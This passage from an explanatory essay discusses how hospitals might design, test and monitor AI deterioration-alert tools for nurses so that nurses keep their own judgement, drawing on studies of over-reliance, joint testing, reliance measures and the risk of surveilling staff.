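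The contrastive explanations did not make participants less likely to follow bad advice. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 cases, and participants followed it in 58% of those cases with either the contrastive or the ordinary explanation. Even people who chose first followed it in 59%. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed directly at a person's own answer is so persuasive that it cancels the protection of having chosen first. A nurse could therefore become more skilled by using such a tool and still follow its wrong advice about a current patient.

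People's sense of competence did not correlate with their actual improvement. Those who chose first felt less competent and less free than those who saw the likely choice, although they learned about as much.

Buçinca and colleagues imagine a clinician who has one drug in mind while the software recommends another. The software could show that the first drug is a common choice because the course is short, but that the second is less likely to interact with the patient's other medicines. For the surgical patient, the screen could read, "Many nurses would put this pulse down to pain, but his last pain score was 2 out of 10 and he is passing less urine." A hospital could predict the nurse's likely choice from guidelines or past decisions. It should use such explanations only for advice that is very likely to be right, because if the nurse's judgement was sound, a persuasive correction could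 lead the nurse to learn the tool's mistake.

### What nursing students have gained

The evidence from nursing concerns AI in teaching. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a meta-analysis, covers 16 studies with 1,647 students. It found a gain in critical thinking of 0.43 standard deviations, but that figure comes from only four of the studies, none of which assigned students at random, and the reviewers rated its certainty as very low. The four courses also had little in common. One paired a chatbot with a two-hour video lesson, and another added an AI tutor to five weeks of simulated births.

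A higher score may disappear in a test without AI, as happened with the Turkish pupils' practice grades, and it may also fade with time. The reviewers marked follow-up as incomplete in six of the nine non-randomised studies, including three of the four on critical thinking.

Extra teaching could explain some of the benefit too. In at least two of the 16 studies, students got an AI exercise on top of the usual teaching, while the comparison group got only the usual teaching. An extra hour with a tutor might have helped as much.

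Courses longer than a week improved practical ability by an average of 1.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 for shorter ones. This fits the idea that skill needs repeated practice, but it is a hint at most, because each average comes from three studies with very different results.

Nurse educators have mostly studied questions other than which designs preserve skill. Hartin and Baretta found that 84% of the 119 papers they reviewed treated generative AI mainly as a way to produce text and a threat to academic honesty. Only 10% discussed how students form a professional identity. Rules against AI-written essays don't prepare students to work with sepsis alerts, which they will do from their first day as nurses.

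### Practice without the tool

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to keep using it without help. A hospital could run its early warning system for every patient but hide the score from the nurse until she has recorded her own level of concern, unless the score is high enough to need an immediate response. This would be safer than switching the system off for some shifts, when patients would lose whatever protection it gives.

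*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) argues that decisions about when to use AI should be made for each task and each trainee, because a rule for a whole year group ignores what an individual can already do. Tasks that need ethical or hands-on judgement should stay between the trainee and a human expert, as should tasks where the trainee would miss too much learning if AI did the work. A student nurse might use an AI assistant to look up a rare drug but always assess a patient's breathing with an experienced nurse.

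Their proposal is untested and requires trainees to judge their own limits. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A supervisor would therefore probably have to choose the tasks at first.

The two colonoscopy studies do not show how much unaided practice is enough to preserve skill, because neither compared different amounts. Doctors in both studies kept doing many examinations without AI, but detection fell within months at the Polish centres and did not decline over three years at the centre in the other study.

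### Simulation and training cases

Simulation lets nurses practise rare events without risk to anyone. Suppose again that 2% of patients deteriorate. A nurse with eight new patients a shift will see about 32 deteriorate in a year of 200 shifts. If she also judges ten past cases a month, half of which ended in deterioration, she will see 60 more a year. The sessions should include plenty of patients who stayed well, or she may start to overestimate the risk to her own patients.

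Clinicians and health students have tested several training programmes that use AI:

- **Breast ultrasound.** In a randomised study that *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology Education* describes, 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify scans. Those who trained with software scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied alone.
- **Tooth decay on X-rays.** *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, also a randomised study, found no significant gain in accuracy from training with AI. The students could still read X-rays independently once it was gone.
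- **Fractures and chest X-rays.** *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that AI training helped medical students to identify hip fractures in one study but made no significant difference to reading chest X-rays in another. The first group practised on 100 cases and the second on 15.
- **Eye disease.** *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training* followed 100 junior eye doctors for a month after their training. Accuracy in managing long-term follow-up rose from about 50% to 92% in those who used the AI simulation and to 58% in those with conventional training. The study did not assign doctors at random, and a gap that large needs confirming.

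These programmes used AI to teach a skill rather than to support daily work. For daily work, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence about clinicians' later unaided skill, the Polish one. That study tested the effect of introducing a tool and did not compare designs. No trial appears to have followed nurses' unaided judgement over months of ordinary work with any of the designs in this section.

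### Finding out what happened

Nurses often hand over a patient and never learn what happened to him. The surgical patient's nurse did hear about his scan. A hospital could make this feedback routine by sending nurses a short message a few days after the shift: "You rated your concern as 7 out of 10 at 8 a.m. The early warning score was 3. A scan found a leak."

The meal experiments suggest that feedback should include an explanation. In all three, people who learned only whether they were right gained 0.14 to 0.19, while those who also got an explanation gained 0.32 to 0.35. A nurse would probably learn more if the message added that a hard abdomen and falling urine output can be early signs of a leak. But the participants were lay people answering questions about food, and a patient's outcome is a less reliable sign of whether a judgment was right than an answer key. A nurse can judge well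 and still see her patient get worse, or miss a warning sign in someone who recovers anyway.

Such a message also makes judging first useful in a second way. A nurse who records her concern before the score appears has made a prediction that she can later compare with the outcome. People who chose first in the meal experiments couldn't learn this way during the test, because they weren't told whether those first choices were right until it was over.

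## How would a hospital build and test such a tool?

Suppose a hospital wants a deterioration tool for the ward where the surgical patient is recovering. The ward has 30 nurses, who each look after eight patients. The hospital has to decide what the tool does, test how nurses perform with it when it is right and when it is wrong, and keep checking after launch. Nobody has tested the whole design described here, and the ward's numbers are invented.

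### Choosing the judgement with nurses

A surgical ward most needs help noticing that a patient is getting worse in time to treat them. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes a Dutch project to develop a camera that monitors patients after heart surgery. It cites research in which deaths after surgical complications were linked more to the hospital than to the patient, which suggests that staff sometimes recognise or treat complications too late.

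Nurses know which of these patients they tend to notice late, but hospitals often fail to ask them. Becker's ASC's *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* reports a 2026 Elsevier survey in which 41% of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflect their views. Only 19% of physicians thought nurses' views were missing. In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 93 studies that found developers had largely excluded nurses from the design of AI for nursing.

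*Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* is a field study in a heart and chest surgery intensive care unit. It concludes that busy staff will use a prediction only if it comes in time for them to act on it and they could not easily have made it themselves.

Before anyone sees a score, the hospital can test the model by running it silently for three months alongside the ward's existing early warning score. Suppose 40 patients deteriorated in that time and the model flagged 24 of them. Nurses had called for help in time for 25 of the 40, and the model flagged only 5 of the 15 they had missed. Those 5 patients are a better guide to what the tool would add than all 24.

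After going through such cases with the nurses, the team decides that the tool should help answer one question, whether a patient needs another examination now or can wait until the next round. The tool does not name a diagnosis or rank the patients. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* describes a Romanian hospital whose software reorders nurses' task lists by estimated urgency. The surgical ward instead lets its nurses set the order, because setting priorities may be a skill that fades easily. That concern is an opinion based on an analogy with pilots.

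### What happens on a round

At 8 a.m. the nurse examines the surgical patient and enters his observations. The software prompts her to rate how worried she is from 0 to 10, and she taps 7. It then shows his low score with three notes: "Pulse up from 82 to 104 since yesterday. Urine output less than half of yesterday's. No abdominal examination recorded today."

Because she is worried and the score is low, the software asks what concerns her. She types "silent, abdomen hard", and her words appear beside the score on the doctors' screen. She can call the surgical team at any point without answering the question. If the score had been high enough to need an urgent response, it would have appeared at once, with the advice "Ask the surgical team to see him within 30 minutes." A few days later she receives a message with her rating, the score, the scan result and a sentence on why a hard abdomen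 can be an early sign of a leak.

| Choice | Reason | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| She rates her concern before she sees the score | People who judged first copied misleading advice less often | An experiment with trainee teachers |
| Urgent scores skip this step | Delay could harm the patient | Opinion |
| The notes are facts she can check | Explanations helped when they made errors easy to see | Maze experiments with lay people |
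| One note points out a missing examination | It sends her back to the patient for information the software lacks | Opinion |
| Urgent advice names an action and a time | She can change either one | Opinion, prompted by an experiment with physicians |
| The extra question appears only when she is worried and the score is low | Pausing before every decision takes too much time | Opinion, based on arithmetic |
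| Her assessment appears beside the score | Colleagues see both, and either can justify a call | Opinion |
| The later message explains the outcome | People learned more from feedback with an explanation | Experiments with lay people choosing meals |

Each rating takes about three seconds, so a nurse with eight patients and three rounds in a shift spends just over a minute on ratings. The written answer takes perhaps 20 seconds, for one or two patients a shift.

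Parts of this design match what nurses say they want. Fernandes and colleagues describe a study in which intensive care nurses wanted a device for detecting pressure injuries to give information at a glance, with colours, few alarms and little interruption. In conference slides, Rossetti (2026) quotes a nurse who wants AI to have "some built-in component for clinical judgment". But in the meal experiment, people gave the best answers with versions they liked less. Nurses should therefore decide which problem the tool addresses and how it fits into a round, but the hospital should decide whether to keep the rating based on a test.

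A hospital could alternate between design and testing. *Human-Centered Design and Iterative Refinement of Tools and Methods* describes a project for cancer outpatients that first studied how staff detect deterioration, then built a prototype and collected data with it, and finally had clinicians try it on realistic written cases.

### Recording disagreement

A nurse who disagrees with the software should have to write as little as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) audited how 87 nurses on 16 wards of a Romanian hospital documented their use of an early warning system. The hospital required nurses to record that they had checked the system's output, note the software version and report any output that did not fit the patient. A mismatch, such as an alert when every vital sign was normal, occurred in 148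 of the 870 audited interactions. Of the 61 nurses who had at least one mismatch, only 38 reported every one they encountered.

On the surgical ward, the software automatically records the time, score and version, and sends the nurse's brief comment to the team that maintains the tool. The nurse does not have to fill in a separate incident form.

The nurse may also need help from someone with more authority. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes a team of critical care-trained nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital who receive alerts from a deterioration index on their phones. They read the record, examine the patient if necessary and work with the ward's nurses as "a second pair of eyes". The surgical ward could send such a team any urgent alert that nobody has answered within 15 minutes, and any case where the nurse remains worried but cannot get a doctor to come.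 Sending the team every alert first would give ward nurses less practice at assessing these patients. This proposed arrangement is also opinion.

### Testing nurses and tool together

Joint testing measures people and tool together, on cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the Ohio State experiment, call their version Joint Activity Testing and outline it in AI Frontiers. The hospital could adapt it as follows:

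1. **Choose the cases.** From the silent run, the team picks patients for whom the tool was strong, middling (for example, a score just below the alert threshold) and wrong. It separates false reassurance from false alarms, because they cause different harm. Experienced nurses agree on the right decision from what staff could have known at the time.
2. **Divide the nurses at random.** One group works with the tool and the other without it, on the same cases.
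3. **Record two decisions.** Every nurse decides whether the patient needs another examination now. Those with the tool then see its output and can change their answer.
4. **Report each kind of case separately.** The hospital compares the two groups on strong, middling and wrong cases before it calculates any average.

The cases should include what a nurse would find at the bedside. The written case might say that the man answers in single words, but not mention that his abdomen is hard until the nurse asks to examine it. Without such findings, she can't catch the tool's error as she would on the ward.

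The number of test cases with wrong advice is a compromise. If the tool is wrong in one case out of ten, a random set of 20 cases contains only about two errors. If the hospital makes the advice wrong in half the cases, nurses will soon distrust the tool more than they would at work. It could instead give each of 40 nurses 20 cases, including two errors drawn from a pool of 20. This yields 80 decisions on wrong advice, enough to estimate the share of right decisions to within about ten percentage points at best. The test would also include another 40 nurses working without the tool, so the ward would have to recruit from other wards.

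Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that joint testing needs expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, but they call it the only reliable way at present to predict what a tool will do in real use. They are promoting their own method, and a trial on wards would give better evidence about the effects on patients. Still, a joint test can reveal a dangerous design before the tool is used in patient care.

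If the test reveals a weakness, correcting the algorithm's errors on the cases that exposed it is not enough. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that every test misses some weaknesses and that corrections can introduce new ones, so hospitals should concentrate on helping staff recognise and recover from failures.

### How a good average hides the failures

Suppose nurses make the right decision in 80% of cases without the tool, and the tool's advice is right in 90% of cases. With the tool, nurses make the right decision in 92% of the cases where its advice is right and 30% of the cases where its advice is wrong.

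| Cases | Decisions | Right without the tool | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 900 | 720 (80%) | 828 (92%) |
| Advice is wrong | 100 | 80 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 858 (85.8%) |

A hospital that reports only the bottom row would show an improvement of almost six points but miss that nurses now fail in 70 of the 100 cases where the advice is wrong, up from 20. The tool adds 108 right decisions and removes 50. If losing a right decision does more than about 2.2 times (108 ÷ 50) as much harm as gaining one prevents, patients are worse off despite the better average.

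The same figures give the accuracy at which the tool starts to help on average:

92% × accuracy + 30% × (1 − accuracy) = 80%

accuracy = (80 − 30) ÷ (92 − 30) = 50 ÷ 62 = about 81%

This threshold can mislead on a ward where few patients deteriorate. If 2% do, software that labels every patient stable is right 98% of the time but misses every patient who deteriorates. The hospital should therefore repeat the calculation for deteriorating patients alone. If the same percentages apply to them, the tool has to flag more than 81% of these patients for nurses' decisions to improve. A tool that flags 80%, like the early warning system in the earlier alert example, would lower the share for whom nurses make the right decision from 80% to 79.6%.

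### Two measures of reliance

The separate results show that nurses do badly when the advice is wrong, but not whether the tool misled them or they would have been wrong anyway. Two measures from earlier research, which Raees and Papangelis describe, separate these cases by using the nurse's first decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which amount to:

relative AI reliance = initially wrong nurses who adopt right advice ÷ all initially wrong nurses who get right advice

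relative self-reliance = initially right nurses who resist wrong advice ÷ all initially right nurses who get wrong advice

In the example, the advice is right for 900 decisions, and nurses' first answers are wrong in 180 of these. If nurses correct 108 of the 180 after seeing the advice and don't change any right answers to wrong ones, relative AI reliance is 108 ÷ 180, or 60%. The advice is wrong for 100 decisions, and nurses' first answers are right in 80 of these. If nurses keep 30 of the 80 right answers and correct none of the 20 wrong ones, relative self-reliance is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

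Counting how often nurses change their minds would not separate corrections from new mistakes. Nurses initially disagree with the tool in 260 cases and switch to its answer in 158 of them, or 61%. Those 158 switches include 108 corrections and 50 new mistakes.

A hospital can also use the measures to judge whether a design change is worthwhile. Suppose a new version of the screen raises self-reliance to 60% but lowers AI reliance to 55%. Nurses would then make 867 right decisions, up from 858. In the cases where the advice is wrong, they would make 48 right decisions, up from 30. The break-even accuracy would fall from 81% to about 74%, so the tool could be wrong more often before it did harm on average.

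The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined figure can mislead. Adding explanations raised people's overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But the explanations did not make people noticeably better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

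Neither measure covers cases in which the nurse and the tool are both wrong from the start. The example has 20 of these. On a ward they could be the most dangerous cases, because nothing prompts anyone to look again, so the hospital should count them separately.

### What changes after months of use

A joint test lasts an hour or two, but nurses will use the tool for years. They may come to trust it too much, start ignoring it or learn where it goes wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had dealt with such changes. They propose comparing people with different histories of using a tool at the same moment. With invented results, the comparison in month six might look like this:

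| Nurses' history with the tool | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Get it for the first time in month six | 88% |
| Have had it since month one | 84% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 77% |

Four effects follow from these figures:

- **Global effect:** 84 − 80 = +4 points, the result of having the tool throughout.
- **Immediate effect:** 88 − 80 = +8 points, the result of getting it for the first time.
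- **Habituation effect:** 84 − 88 = −4 points, the result of having got used to it.
- **Skilling effect:** 77 − 80 = −3 points, the result of losing it after regular use. A negative figure suggests deskilling.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An ordinary trial comparing nurses who always had the tool with nurses who never did would show only the 4-point gain. It would not show that habit had halved the initial benefit or that nurses had become worse at working alone.

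Wang and Baiocchi point out that a negative habituation effect could mean that people follow the tool too readily or that they have begun to ignore it, and suggest interviews to find out which. The two measures of reliance would also help, because self-reliance falls if nurses follow the tool too readily and AI reliance falls if they ignore it. If the tool is harmful at first but helps later, nurses should practise with it on realistic cases before they use it for patients.

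Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some get it at different times, and some lose it at different times. They warn against the common alternative of switching the tool on and off at random for each decision. A nurse who sees scores for half of her patients may carry habits from treating those patients over to the other half, which would bias the comparison.

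The surgical ward is too small for this design. Six monthly periods require 12 groups, which leaves two or three nurses in each. The method also assumes that one person's access to the tool does not affect another's decisions, but nurses hand patients over and talk to one another. Several hospitals could assign whole wards to the different schedules instead. On its own, the surgical ward can at least repeat the joint test after six months and check how well its nurses judge cases without the tool.

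### Monitoring after launch

Once the tool is in use, the hospital can track how often nurses override it and what happens to those patients. However, comparing their outcomes with those of patients for whom nurses followed the tool is misleading. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a trial on general wards in which software issued alerts for 2,906 admissions and staff were free to ignore them. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of these patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of this group and 2.07% of the rest.

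The difference does not prove that responding to alerts halved the risk, because the staff's response determined which group each patient was in. A ward that is understaffed one night might miss alerts and, independently, treat patients more slowly. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but records rarely capture how busy a shift was. For the same reason, the surgical ward cannot judge its nurses' overrides by comparing outcomes after overridden and accepted alerts.

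A better method is to review individual cases. Each month, two experienced nurses could read ten overridden alerts and ten accepted ones, chosen at random. With the outcome hidden, they would judge each decision by what the nurse could have known, then read what happened. If they knew the outcome first, they might criticise a sensible decision because the patient later got worse.

They should also review every patient who deteriorated without an alert. An audit that starts from alerts, as the Romanian one did, cannot find these patients. The review also needs time. Tănase and colleagues estimated that their hospital's audit took about 45 minutes per nurse.

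The hospital should meanwhile track the tool's accuracy itself, because the heart-sound experiment showed that users can fail to notice even a severe decline in accuracy. If the tool flags too few deteriorating patients to reach the break-even point, the hospital should switch it off and find the cause before turning it back on.

**Unaided checks** measure how well nurses judge cases without the tool, which the case reviews cannot do. Every three months, each nurse judges ten past cases and then gets the answers with explanations. With 30 nurses, each check produces 300 decisions. If about 80% are right, a fall of less than six percentage points between two checks could easily be due to chance, so the ward should look for a trend over a year or more. It should report nurses who joined after the launch separately, since they may never have learned to judge cases without the tool.

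Much of this monitoring plan is opinion. *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) also recommends learning from incidents, auditing the use of AI and strengthening nurses' confidence to raise concerns, but its framework is conceptual. There is little evidence that feedback changes what nurses do with such a system. In the Romanian study, nurses who received feedback from audits had higher odds of following the documentation rules (odds ratio 1.56), but the plausible range, 0.66 to 3.69, includes no effect and lower odds.

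### When monitoring becomes surveillance

The records that help a hospital improve the tool can also be used against its nurses. They show when each nurse examined a patient, how worried she was, how often she disagreed with the software and whether she was right. In a survey reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of hospital nursing professionals said that their behaviour was tracked.

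Nurses have reason to worry about how managers use such data. KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), a reprint of The Markup's investigation of Kaiser Permanente's call centres, quotes current and former nurses who said managers routinely criticised those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call. On the surgical ward, a nurse who expects her manager to count her disagreements with the tool can avoid them by guessing its score and entering a matching level of concern. The hospital would then lose the independent judgement that the rating is supposed to capture, and its data would overstate how often nurses agree with the tool.

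Individual results are also too unreliable for appraisal. A nurse who is right 80% of the time in the long run has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer of ten cases right. On a ward of 30 such nurses, an average of three or four would appear to be struggling at each check through bad luck alone.

The hospital should therefore give individual results only to the nurse concerned, and show managers figures for the whole ward. The Romanian study is a partial model. The researchers kept the key that linked names to results, so the nurses' hospital could not learn from the study which of them had broken a rule. Through routine monitoring, that hospital had separately identified six nurses who had passed patient data to unapproved AI tools. It gave them further training and did not discipline anyone.

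Because individual results are confidential, a manager may not find out that a nurse needs help. A senior nurse with no say in pay or promotion could offer to go through the cases with any nurse who wants to. If a nurse's decisions seriously endanger a patient, the hospital can investigate as it would have before it had the tool, starting from what happened to the patient rather than from the nurse's record of disagreements.
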